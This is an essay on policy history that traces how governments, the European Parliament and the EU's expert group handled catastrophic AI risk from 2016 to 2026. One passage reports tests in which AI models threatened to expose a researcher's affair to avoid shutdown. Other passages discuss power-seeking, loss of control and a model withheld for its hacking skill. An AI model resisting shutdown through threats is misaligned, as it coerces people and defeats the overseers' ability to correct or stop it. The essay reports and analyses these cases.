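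Rindels's *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future* reports that Musk wanted a regulator for AI, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that oversees American air safety. He argued that companies were under pressure to keep up with their competitors, so someone had to make all of them pause and check that their systems were safe. He doubted that companies would leave the country over reasonable rules, since Boeing hadn't.

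Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, said he had spent much of his time in office trying to get rid of regulations. He was surprised that Musk wanted new ones "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". Ducey objected to the remedy but did not say the danger was imaginary. He also had a point about the comparison with aviation. Regulators test aircraft against standards that engineers developed over decades, partly by investigating crashes, and in 2017 nobody had comparable standards for advanced AI.

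Musk largely gave way when Ducey and John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, pressed him for specifics. He replied that government should first get a better understanding of what AI developers were achieving, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*. Less than three weeks later he narrowed the request again, telling investors that government should have "insight", which was "different from oversight", and decide on rules afterwards (Korosec, 2017, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*). Ducey could have agreed to this without contradicting anything he had said.

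Hickenlooper took the warning more seriously. He told NPR that "you could have heard a pin drop", and that he had thought about the warning more than anything else he heard that weekend. He also understood why Musk wanted to act early, since regulating a technology people already use means "taking away something from somebody who's already got it". He suggested that governors from both parties work through possible solutions together.

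Little seems to have come of it. The National Governors Association's *NGA Summer Meeting Highlights Innovation, International Collaboration* (2017) mentions Musk's appearance only as a question-and-answer session. Sandoval's new initiative for the governors was about technological innovation, especially in energy and transport. Musk had brought the governors no agreement to sign, but at the same meeting the association announced that 38 of them had signed a compact on cybersecurity, pledging to improve how their states managed and defended their computer systems. Governors were evidently willing to act on a technical danger when hackers were already attacking and someone had written down what to do.

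He also gave busy politicians reasons to discount his warning, though none of them made it false. He told the governors that people wouldn't know how to react until they saw "robots going down the street and killing people", which is close to how films portray the danger. His company had other business with the governors too. Rules on whether carmakers could sell directly to the public came up in his private meetings with at least three of them.

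### A warning in the European Parliament

In Europe, one warning came from a politician, Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist who was preparing the European Parliament's position on the law of robots. In her draft of 31 May, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Delvaux (2016) warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, she wrote, this could threaten humanity's ability to control its own creation and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species".

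By the time the Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017, most of that warning had gone:

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI might surpass people | "Within the space of a few decades" | "In the long-term" |
| Consequence | Possible loss of control and threat to human survival | None given |
| European agency for robotics and AI | "Calls for the creation of" one | Asks the Commission "to consider" one |
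| Research on risk | Programmes with short-term checks on "real risks" | Research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities" |
| Human control | No general demand | Humans should control intelligent machines "at all times" |

Members of the European Parliament removed the reason for alarm, but as the last two rows show, their *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) called for more research on long-term risks than Delvaux had, and for a guarantee of human control. They would hardly have added either if they had simply thought the subject ridiculous.

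It isn't clear who struck out the words about survival. One committee amendment changed "a few decades" to "a long-term perspective" and kept the warning about control. Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's work, lists it in *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*, which suggests that Delvaux proposed the softer date herself. Another amendment, from October 2016, moved the danger to "some future point" but also kept the reference to survival, according to Parltrack. The deletion must have come from someone else's amendment or from a compromise between the parties.

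Delvaux doesn't seem to have made an issue of it. After the vote, she told EU Reporter (2017) she was disappointed that the right-wing parties had refused to consider the possible effects on jobs. Her practical proposals had never had much to do with human survival. She wanted a register of advanced robots, the agency, and rules on who pays when a robot causes damage. She started with liability because of the stage the technology had reached.

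The Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law but can't make it do so. Sources in Brussels told Delano (2017), a Luxembourg magazine, that the report was far-fetched, and the Commission did not seem eager to create the agency or write a liability law. It had not created the agency by 2023.

### What survives the test

Ignorance does not explain these leaders' approach. An American president discussed superintelligence in an interview, governors heard about it from one of the most famous businessmen in the world, and the European Parliament's legal affairs committee had a draft that alluded to human extinction without naming it. Boris Johnson mentioned terminators in a speech at the UN, so he knew of the idea at least from film.

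This doesn't show that the officials who wrote national strategies were equally well informed. A drafter in Prague or Brussels may have encountered the argument only in a newspaper. A single warning from Musk is also different from a briefing on how a system with a harmless goal might resist being switched off.

This evidence supports long timelines as an explanation, since Obama gave them as a reason and the European Parliament moved the danger further into the future. It also supports doubt, since Obama said "if ever" and the sources in Brussels thought Delvaux's report far-fetched. The lack of a remedy fits all four cases, because an official who believed all of these warnings would still have had to work out what to do about AGI. The speakers in Pittsburgh wanted research, Musk retreated from a regulator to "insight" within weeks, Obama proposed benchmarks, and Delvaux proposed liability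 rules.

The three usually came together, so the cases don't show which mattered most. The cases are also a poor test of whether officials feared ridicule, because Obama, Hickenlooper and Delvaux all spoke up, and officials who kept quiet would not appear in a record of public statements.

### Whether leaving it out was a mistake

Some people think governments were right not to treat AI as a catastrophic risk. If so, their choice seems to need no explanation based on lobbying, taboos or gaps between ministries.

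The main argument for this view, made in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), is that money and attention are limited, other harms are more urgent, and AGI is remote enough to leave plenty of time. Brookings adds that work on the faults of current systems may provide clues to controlling later ones. It was defending the priorities of 2025, and its defence has weakened since. Its case that AGI was remote relied partly on signs that AI progress had slowed, but progress continued, and models now prove theorems.

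The same argument is much stronger for 2016. No AI system at the time could have escaped human control, biased software was already hurting people, and even Bostrom thought it was too early to regulate. By waiting until 2023, governments avoided writing rules for a kind of AI that nobody ended up building.

A second line of defence is that the danger itself is unproven. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

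1. Power would help an AI system to achieve many different goals.
2. Many AI systems will therefore pursue some power.
3. Many will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

Only the third implies an existential catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the first two. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system might likewise have several goals that restrain one another. A system that cared slightly too much about green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophic system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that nothing could outweigh it. Thorstad asked a language model whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

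A model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do when acting on its own. Brookings itself cites tests in which Anthropic's models sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut them down. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments for the third claim fail, but that wouldn't show that the claim is false or very unlikely. Power-seeking is also only one way AI could cause mass death.

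In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) calls existential fears far-fetched and a distraction, but he counts amateurs using AI to make chemical or biological weapons among the "real and urgent risks". A biological weapon could kill millions, so someone can agree with MacCarthy about superintelligence and still think that governments should have paid attention to catastrophic risk.

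The omission can be called a failure even if AGI wasn't close in 2016. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark wrote in 2014 that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". If the answer was uncertain and finding out might take decades, work should have started before anyone needed the answer. First steps, such as a small office to follow progress or a duty to report the largest training runs, would have cost very little compared with what governments were spending to promote AI. As Hickenlooper saw, delay also made it harder to act, because each year more companies and customers had something to lose.

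Critics can also judge officials by their own standard, because Obama and his advisers wanted to wait for signs that general AI was approaching. By 2020 language models were showing some of the signs that researchers had named in 2016, yet American advisers were still writing that general AI was decades away. The lack of a licensing law in 2016 is easier to defend than the lack of anyone responsible for noticing those signs in 2020.

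The absence of a catastrophe before 2023 doesn't prove that governments were right, just as a house that never burns down doesn't prove that insuring it was foolish. A catastrophe next year also wouldn't prove that Obama had reasoned badly from what he knew in 2016.

Historians should ask why officials dismissed catastrophic AI risk, whether or not they were right to. In 1976 the sociologist David Bloor proposed that scholars explain true and false beliefs in the same way, rather than crediting the true ones to evidence and the false ones to bias or pressure. This rule is useful here because people can reach a correct conclusion for a bad reason. An official who dismissed AI catastrophe because it reminded him of a film might have been right, but only by luck, and he would misjudge the next danger if he reasoned the same way. Another official might have read the surveys, consulted good scientists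 and still been wrong.

The claim that governments judged correctly is also a claim about causes, since it implies that somebody made a judgement. A published argument and an interview with the president are good evidence that the White House did so in 2016. Most other governments published strategies that give no sign that anyone considered the question. People who call the omission a failure can also mistake its causes if they assume that only pressure or cowardice could have produced it. Some officials, such as Felten, had thought about the danger and sincerely doubted it.

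## How long-term risks were cut from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines

Most governments published their AI strategies only as finished texts, so outsiders can't see what the drafters took out. The EU's High-Level Expert Group (HLEG), however, published a draft of its ethics guidelines in December 2018 and a final version in April 2019, after cutting most of a passage on long-term risks. Several participants then described the arguments in public.

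### The group and its rules

*No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta that AlgorithmWatch republished in English, reports that 23 of the HLEG's 52 members came from companies such as Google, IBM, Nokia and Airbus. Klöver and Fanta put the total at 26 with trade associations included, and counted only four experts in ethics. The group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, and an SAP employee was also a member.

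The AI risk community was also represented among the members by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk. He had also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), as its *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019) mentions.

Members had to adopt the guidelines by consensus and could vote only if that failed. Anyone could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. Smuha (2019), who had coordinated the group for the Commission but wrote in her own name, argued in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the consensus rule stopped any one interest group from imposing its views. The rule also gave determined members a lot of power over individual passages, because colleagues who wanted a unanimous document had reason to drop anything that might make someone walk out.

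### From red lines to a footnote

A leaked early draft listed "Red Lines for the application of AI", uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". The quotations come from Freshfields, a law firm that took part in the HLEG's workshops. By December the group had replaced the list with "critical concerns" and admitted that its members disagreed about how serious these were. Four of the concerns were identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, scoring citizens, and autonomous weapons.

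The fifth was about the longer term. In the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), members called such concerns "by their very nature speculative" and accepted that their probability might be very low. But they wrote that the harm could in some instances be very high, and gave three examples:

- **Artificial consciousness.** A conscious machine might suffer, and might need rights.
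- **Artificial moral agents.** These are systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them, which could make it harder to hold people responsible.
- **Self-improving AGI.** Its designers could carefully give it human values and still have no assurance that the successors it built would keep them.

A notice above the passage called it "highly controversial" and asked for the public's views. The whole draft drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The commenters were as divided on AGI as the members were.

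| | December 2018 draft | April 2019 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Position | In the chapter on ethical principles | Among examples at the end |
| Dangers named in the main text | Artificial consciousness, moral agents, self-improving AGI | None |
| Explanation of the dangers | A footnote on each | None |
| Disagreement | A notice that members had not agreed | A footnote that lists the dangers and adds that many people find them unrealistic |
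| Advice | Spend resources on reducing uncertainty about long-term risks | Assess the subject regularly |

The April version kept a short paragraph in which the group still recommended bearing possible long-term concerns in mind. Klöver and Fanta therefore overstated the cut when they wrote that the section had "disappeared completely" apart from the footnote. But the April version did not explain why an advanced AI system might be dangerous.

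The December passage was hardly alarmist either. The group did not mention extinction, and said its examples seemed to belong to "the very distant future". It also put loss of control next to machine consciousness, and the final footnote treats all the examples alike. But these are separate questions, and a member who thought conscious machines absurd could still have taken self-improving AGI seriously.

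### Who removed the red lines

Thomas Metzinger, the German philosopher on the HLEG, was responsible for defining the red lines with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. They held several workshops, and according to Klöver and Fanta, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, identifying people by facial recognition, and covert AI systems. Metzinger said that industry members then pressed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document.

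Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, similarly said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DigitalEurope, had made sure the term was removed. DigitalEurope's members included Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Bitkom (2019), a German association that belongs to DigitalEurope, welcomed the final guidelines as a basis for every company developing or using AI in Europe. This suggests the industry was content with the result but doesn't show how it came about.

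Metzinger and Pachl both criticized the industry, but they described the same events, and Pachl named the person she held responsible. Companies also had an obvious interest, since some sold facial recognition. Lobbying is therefore a good explanation for the loss of the red lines, although Bergmann's part in drafting them shows that industry members did not all think alike.

As Smuha pointed out, the group wrote in the final guidelines that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and can't be weighed against other goals. Developers who could find no ethically acceptable trade-off were not to go ahead with the system in that form. Metzinger therefore exaggerated when he said that no non-negotiable principles were left. But the group no longer specified which uses were off limits, so a company could always argue that its own product was acceptable.

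None of the red lines that Klöver and Fanta described was about superintelligence. The evidence that companies had those red lines removed therefore doesn't show who cut the passage on AGI, and Klöver and Fanta did not blame industry for that cut.

### Who cut the passage on long-term risks

Klöver and Fanta reported that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. Neither academic seems to have published an account of the episode, so the report rests on interviews with members by Klöver and Fanta, who did not say which member told them.

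The threat would have been consistent with Floridi's opinions. He called such scenarios "at best distracting and at worst irresponsible" in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*. He argues that AI succeeds at tasks without being intelligent, and that this doesn't lead to a singularity. Klöver and Fanta also noted that he had recently been willing to advise Google on ethics. Google's invitation can't have been the source of his doubts, because he had been publicly dismissing fears of superintelligence since at least 2016.

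Smuha did not mention a threat, but her account fits the report in other ways. She wrote that no subject had caused as much discussion as AGI and artificial moral agents, and that members argued about them "until the last hour of the last meeting". On the most controversial points, including AGI, members often did not divide by whether they came from companies, academia or civil society. If companies had been trying to remove AGI against everyone else's wishes, she would probably have seen a clearer split. As a Commission employee she had some reason to play down conflict between industry and its critics, but she was open about how long the dispute had lasted.

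She also explained that most members accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but they disagreed about whether AGI and moral agents were such risks. Her account closely matches the April text, in which the group kept a general paragraph about the long term and moved the disputed examples into a footnote.

Supporters of the passage tried to save it. Häggström, the Swedish mathematician who had written about AI risk for the European Parliament, was not on the HLEG but helped Metzinger with some wording near the end. The day after publication, Häggström wrote that none of that wording had made the final version. He also quoted Metzinger, who had complained in a newspaper that the real substance on "long-term risks, concrete applications, and case studies" had been destroyed.

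The case studies were probably dropped for lack of time. The group had planned to test its checklist for developers on a few uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, before releasing the final version. Smuha wrote that there wasn't time because the Commission had given the group's 52 members nine months and they were also preparing a second report. The Commission agreed to a trial period after publication instead. The three losses Metzinger listed together may therefore have had different causes.

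### The advice from Cambridge

The HLEG had asked the public what to do about the long-term passage. Avin and Belfield, who submitted advice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), praised the draft but did not defend the passage. They recommended technical and organisational measures, mostly from a 2018 report on how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might misuse AI over the next five years. The measures included attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses, protecting whistleblowers, and assessing the risks of some research before publishing it.

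Avin and Belfield made a more ambitious suggestion, that monitoring the hardware, talent, code and data that go into AI might be appropriate in some circumstances, and pointed to existing controls on nuclear material. A government worried about AGI could have used such monitoring to find out who was close to building it. But Avin and Belfield justified it as a way to prevent misuse, and criticised the "robot apocalypse" trope as unhelpful in discussing AI.

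Bostrom and Soares had shown the same caution towards the White House in 2016. The caution may have been sensible, since a group that couldn't agree on whether AGI was realistic might still accept safety testing. CSER may also have left the argument to Tallinn, though he does not seem to have described his part in it. Either way, CSER's submission did little to help the passage's supporters.

Even the modest requests had mixed results. Avin and Belfield thought robustness and safety worked best as separate requirements, as they were in the draft, but the group merged them when it cut its list from ten requirements to seven.

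### Metzinger's charge of ethics washing

Metzinger took his complaints to the European Parliament on 19 March 2019, the last day of the HLEG's final meeting before it delivered the guidelines. In his slides, he warned of ethics washing, called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and short-sighted, and listed AGI and artificial consciousness among the unsolved issues. The slides are useful evidence because he made them at the time, years before AGI became a popular subject in Brussels.

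In April he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He thought trustworthy AI was a story for developing future markets, with ethics as decoration for an investment strategy. But he had signed the guidelines, as had every other member, and he also called them the best in the world on the subject.

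In 2021 he told Forschung & Lehre, a German magazine for academics, that Europe was exactly right to treat trustworthiness as a selling point. The HLEG had written in its draft that it wanted to use ethics to develop "a unique brand of AI". Members who saw the document partly as an advertisement had a reason to leave out the risk of machines escaping human control, though no participant has reported anyone making that argument.

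Some evidence supports the charge of delay. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for the group's second report, which covered policy and investment, including regulation. Klöver and Fanta reported that work on it had stopped in November 2018 because the group feared the ethics guidelines would be late. They thought the halt suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws.

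The group published the second report on 26 June 2019, only about a month later than planned, and recommended that the EU explore binding rules on its critical concerns. Smuha also objected that it made little sense to blame the HLEG for writing voluntary guidelines, since the Commission had asked for them. Lobbyists had got the red lines out of the guidelines, but the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included at least one of them, the ban on social scoring. AGI did not return in the proposal, perhaps because the doubts about it went well beyond industry.

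Metzinger told a conference of university leaders in Paris that he wanted universities to take the ethics debate "out of the hands of the industry", according to Times Higher Education. That might have saved the red lines, but not necessarily the passage on long-term risks, if the people who threatened to leave over it were professors.

### Doubt or lobbying

Under a consensus rule, a few determined academics could have forced the cut without help from companies. If Klöver and Fanta's report is right, academics' doubts mattered at least as much as lobbying in this case. Smuha's account suggests the same and doesn't depend on the reported threat.

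Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Smuha described an argument over whether the risks were real, not over whether developers could do anything about them. The group was certainly writing for people who build and use AI, and a checklist for a company making hiring software had no obvious place for a question about superintelligence. But the December draft had also suggested a cheap first step, spending something on finding out more. Fear of ridicule didn't keep the subject out of the discussion, since members argued about it for months. It may have influenced the sceptics, who perhaps did not want their names on a document that readers would compare to a film.

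Most of the detailed testimony comes from Metzinger, his ally Häggström, and Pachl, who were all disappointed or critical. If Metzinger was the source for the report of the threat, it is more believable, because he generally blamed industry and this story blames his fellow academics. But Dignum and Floridi might describe the dispute as an ordinary disagreement over wording, and they might not have been the most important opponents. Members from industry, who made up half the group, may also have quietly supported them. Members' written comments on the drafts from February and March 2019 would be better evidence than these recollections.

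The HLEG was also only an advisory panel. On the day the HLEG published the guidelines, the Commission endorsed their seven requirements, none of which mentions AGI. The experts had already reduced the warnings about advanced AI to a short paragraph and a footnote, so the Commission had no need to reject them.

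## What the policy shifts since 2023 reveal about the causes

In September 2023, four years after the HLEG published its guidelines, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen echoed a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). Several other governments also began to name catastrophic AI risk as a policy concern that year. Official concern has since fallen and partly recovered, so the explanations can now be tested against three shifts.

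A proposed cause is more plausible if governments changed course when it changed, and less plausible if they changed course while it stayed the same. This test is rough because there are only a few governments to compare, they watched one another, and several possible causes changed within weeks in the spring of 2023. A cause may also have been real even if governments changed course while it remained, because strong enough pressure can overcome an obstacle without removing it.

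### Eight weeks in Britain

The British government left the clearest trail.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| Late March | The Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause on training anything larger |
| 29 March | The government publishes its "pro-innovation" white paper |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public, and he warns about AI |
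| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Researchers and executives sign the statement on extinction risk |
| June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
| 26 October | The government publishes a paper on the risks of future AI |
| 1–2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park |

In the white paper, the government called it "premature to take specific regulatory action in response to foundation models", the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Eight weeks later, Downing Street reported in *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023) that Sunak and the three company heads had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The Guardian's *No 10 acknowledges ‘existential’ risk of AI for first time*, reprinted by RNA News, treated this as a milestone. The 2021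 strategy had mentioned non-aligned AGI, but it came from two ministries rather than the prime minister's office.

The public turn therefore falls between 29 March and 24 May. The extinction statement appeared six days too late to have caused it.

Ministers may have privately changed their minds somewhat earlier. The white paper was more than a year late, so it may reflect officials' views in 2022 better than Sunak's views in March 2023. The government's science office began consulting experts on future risks in April, before Hinton's departure became public.

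The government changed what it said about the danger much faster than it changed the rules. On 24 May it was still defending the white paper. In October, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, Sunak said companies should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not "rush to regulate". In February 2024 his government accepted that binding rules for the most capable systems might become necessary, but did not propose any. Labour promised such rules in its 2024 manifesto, but was still delaying them a year after winning the election.

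### Which causes had changed

| Explanation | Had its cause changed by November 2023? |
|---|---|
| Distant dates | Yes. Several people at leading laboratories thought some form of AGI possible within five to ten years |
| Sceptical scientists | Partly. Some of the field's most eminent researchers had raised the alarm, while others still dismissed it |
| Industry lobbying | Partly. Three leading companies warned of extinction, but Meta objected to the focus on safety |
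| AI ethics community | No. It was as active as before and openly hostile to the new talk of extinction |
| Remits | Yes, but mostly after the turn |
| Evidence and tools | Only a little |
| Fear of ridicule | Yes, at about the same time |
| Cautious AI risk community | Yes. Some of its members were publicly demanding a pause |
| Low salience | No. Hardly any voters named AI as a leading problem |

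The policy shifts since 2023 give the least support to two explanations, the influence of the AI ethics community and low public concern about AI. Governments took up catastrophic risk even though campaigners against bias were still pressing their case and voters still gave AI little weight.

The British government redirected money it had set aside for competitiveness towards safety because the prime minister had already become interested in the danger. In the spring of 2023 it had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to secure "sovereign capabilities" and spread the use of AI. In June Sunak put Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter, in charge of the taskforce and turned it towards safety. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind.

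Meanwhile, officials were fighting over who was in charge of AI. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman investigation based on dozens of mostly anonymous interviews, lists a new ministry, the Office for AI, a minister for AI and several digital units among the competitors. None had clear authority over AI. The prime minister's office, rather than any of them, named the existential threat, as one would expect if people without a department to run can talk about catastrophe more freely.

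The evidence had barely improved. On 28 November 2023, four weeks after the summit, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, told a House of Lords committee that she could explain in detail how a new case of swine flu might become a pandemic. For AI, she said, nobody had "an engineer's description" of how we would get from the present to a catastrophe (the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023)). Governments can evidently name a danger without the evidence they would normally want.

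The lack of evidence helps explain why no law followed. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Sunak doubted in October that anyone could write sensible rules for a technology the government did not yet properly understand.

### Rival readings of the turn

ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, and ministers could try it for themselves. MPs' awareness of AI before and after its release suggests how much this mattered. In 2021 James Phillips, a neuroscientist who had joined Downing Street under Dominic Cummings, warned a group of MPs that AI models could absorb someone else's politics. One asked him, "What's AI?" In 2023 MPs cited the pause letter in a debate on data protection.

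ChatGPT and GPT-4 could not have escaped human control, but they changed people's expectations of the next models. The UK Government's science office consulted more than 50 experts for the October paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. Their estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Officials could have taken such a wide range as a reason to wait, as Obama's advisers did in 2016, but they declined to rule out an existential threat. They reasoned that to pose one, AI systems would have to outpace safeguards, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off.

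The timing also fits well with endorsement by eminent scientists as a cause of the policy shift. Hinton's warning became public three weeks before the Downing Street meeting, and ministers could not dismiss him as an outsider to the field. He also gave the government an argument about AI risk that did not depend on killer robots. According to Dunn, officials had first worried about a "Terminator 2 scenario" in which chatbots launch nuclear weapons. Hinton pointed out to Alex Burghart, then a Cabinet Office minister, that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting", and asked what a superintelligence might persuade people to do.

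This reading can't be fully separated from the first, because Hinton had changed his own mind partly after seeing what language models could do. He also made it respectable to worry, so his warning is equally good evidence for the explanation based on ridicule. But many scientists remained sceptical, and the government chose which scientists to put at the centre of its summit.

The AI companies played a direct part in the policy shift. Henry de Zoete, a Downing Street adviser who had worked with Sam Altman of OpenAI, told the head of the civil service that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023, Altman played Sunak a convincing fake of the prime minister's own voice. The demonstration was weak evidence that AI would escape human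 control, but it was probably memorable.

It is less clear who pushed whom at the meeting on 24 May. Ritchie and colleagues write that the company heads discussed the severity of existential risk and argued that Britain could lead a summit. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), two people with knowledge of the meeting recalled that the conversation was polite and about growth until Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the risks and inviting them to a summit that his government was already planning. He supposedly asked why they had signed a worrying declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the declaration wasn't published until six days later. Sunak may have heard about it in advance, or the witnesses may have merged two memories, so their account is weak evidence that he took the lead.

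If the companies were steering the government, they did not get everything they wanted. Sunak obtained a promise of early access to their models for testing. His officials then asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and the companies' most valuable secret. The companies refused, and the officials dropped the request after finding that they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface. TIME reports that they thought keeping the companies friendly was more important than pressing them. This episode is good evidence that the companies influenced what the institute could do, but weaker evidence that they created the concern about AI. One former official remembered Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complaining, "You're putting people off AI." The government's own scientists also warned in the October paper that many of the people who predicted AGI would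 arrive soon had a commercial interest in it.

An existing network of advisers can explain the speed of the British response. De Zoete and Hogarth already had contacts in the industry, as did Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised Sunak on AI. A House of Lords committee had also proposed a summit on ethical AI in 2018, to be held the following year. But parts of this network had been in place for some time without changing policy. Cummings arrived in Downing Street in July 2019 wearing an OpenAI T-shirt and stayed until November 2020. Well-placed sympathisers were apparently not enough to shift policy before there was a model to show people.

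Sunak's own choice shaped at least the form of the policy shift. He knew Silicon Valley and was looking for a role for Britain after Brexit. Boris Johnson had resigned before ChatGPT was released, so it is hard to say how he would have responded to it.

### Washington and Brussels

Other governments acted in the same months, which limits how much of the shift Sunak's interests can explain. President Biden's order on reporting large training runs coincided with the Bletchley summit, and EU lawmakers were adding rules for general-purpose AI to the AI Act. They initially reserved the strictest duties for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold only a handful of models met.

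The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, offers a useful series because its leaders have issued statements on AI under several governments. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, traces how they changed:

| G7 text | Dangers it covers |
|---|---|
| Charlevoix vision, 2018 | Accountability, security, gender and other biases, misuse |
| Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | Biological threats, cybersecurity, "self-replicating" models |
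| Statement on AI for Prosperity, 2025 | Strain on power grids, exclusion from the technological revolution |

Seven governments with different leaders and advisers had all accepted the middle text, so something they had in common, such as ChatGPT or the scientists' warnings, explains this better than the influence of any one prime minister. But they did not reach their conclusions independently. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, said the code drew heavily on voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House.

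Only Britain put £100 million into testing, about ten times the budget of the American institute that opened at the same time. Sunak and his advisers plausibly explain that difference.

### The reversal of 2025

The third G7 text did not contain the word "safety". By then the change was visible almost everywhere. In February 2025 France hosted a summit in the series that began at Bletchley and called it the AI Action Summit. Whittlestone thought this shift from "safety" to "action" perhaps best illustrated how much governments' interest had changed. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Within days the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new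 task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

AI kept improving through these policy shifts. Models were completing longer and longer tasks, and researchers expected human-level AI sooner than they had in 2022. If official concern depended only on expected dates, it should have risen. Hinton and the other eminent scientists had not withdrawn their warnings. AI's progress and the scientists' warnings may have started the 2023 turn, but they were not enough to sustain it.

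Several other things had changed. President Trump had returned to office and revoked Biden's order on his first day. His supporters saw the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released that January, as a sign that the United States might lose the race. AI companies were also earning far more money, which gave governments more to protect.

Kraus argues convincingly that Trump can't be the whole explanation, because France had already joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose binding rules for general-purpose models. Mistral had raised €105 million that June, and Cédric O, a former digital minister and one of its co-founders, warned that compliance costs "could kill" it. The AI advances that frightened some officials also made others more eager to compete.

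The British case supports the same conclusion. In November 2024 Demis Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak the year before on whether AI posed an existential threat, addressed Keir Starmer's new cabinet. This time he described AI as a source of growth and a way to run the state more cheaply. Simon Case, then head of the civil service, told Dunn that ministers who had just discovered how difficult their jobs were thought, "This is the way out of this problem." Case was speaking more than a year later, but his recollection fits the AI Opportunities Action Plan that the government published in January 2025.

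Britain retreated less from catastrophic risk than it might seem. When the institute changed its name, it said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It had always tested models for loss of control and for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, so the subjects it dropped were those of the AI ethics community. Starmer's government "poured resources" into it, according to The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026). This is some of the best evidence that remits matter. Creating an office did not cause the 2023 turn, but once officials had a budget and a duty to test models, they kept testing them after the prime minister who had hired them left office.

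Interest in AI ethics and in catastrophic risk also declined together in Washington. Some Republicans regarded "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing policy. Senator Ted Cruz accused one AI policy group of promoting standards that matched "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". This fits poorly with the idea that the two subjects compete for a fixed supply of attention, since ministers who lost interest in one did not turn to the other. Vance's Paris speech shows nearly the opposite of what Bareis and colleagues claim, which is that his ties to technology investors helped to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy.

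### Mythos and the American measures of 2026

In 2025 Whittlestone predicted that "a stunning new capability" or a conspicuous failure might revive political interest in AI safety. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software.

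About eight weeks later President Trump signed an executive order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It has three main parts that concern new models:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and defends government networks, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
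- Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
- Developers and the government choose those partners together.

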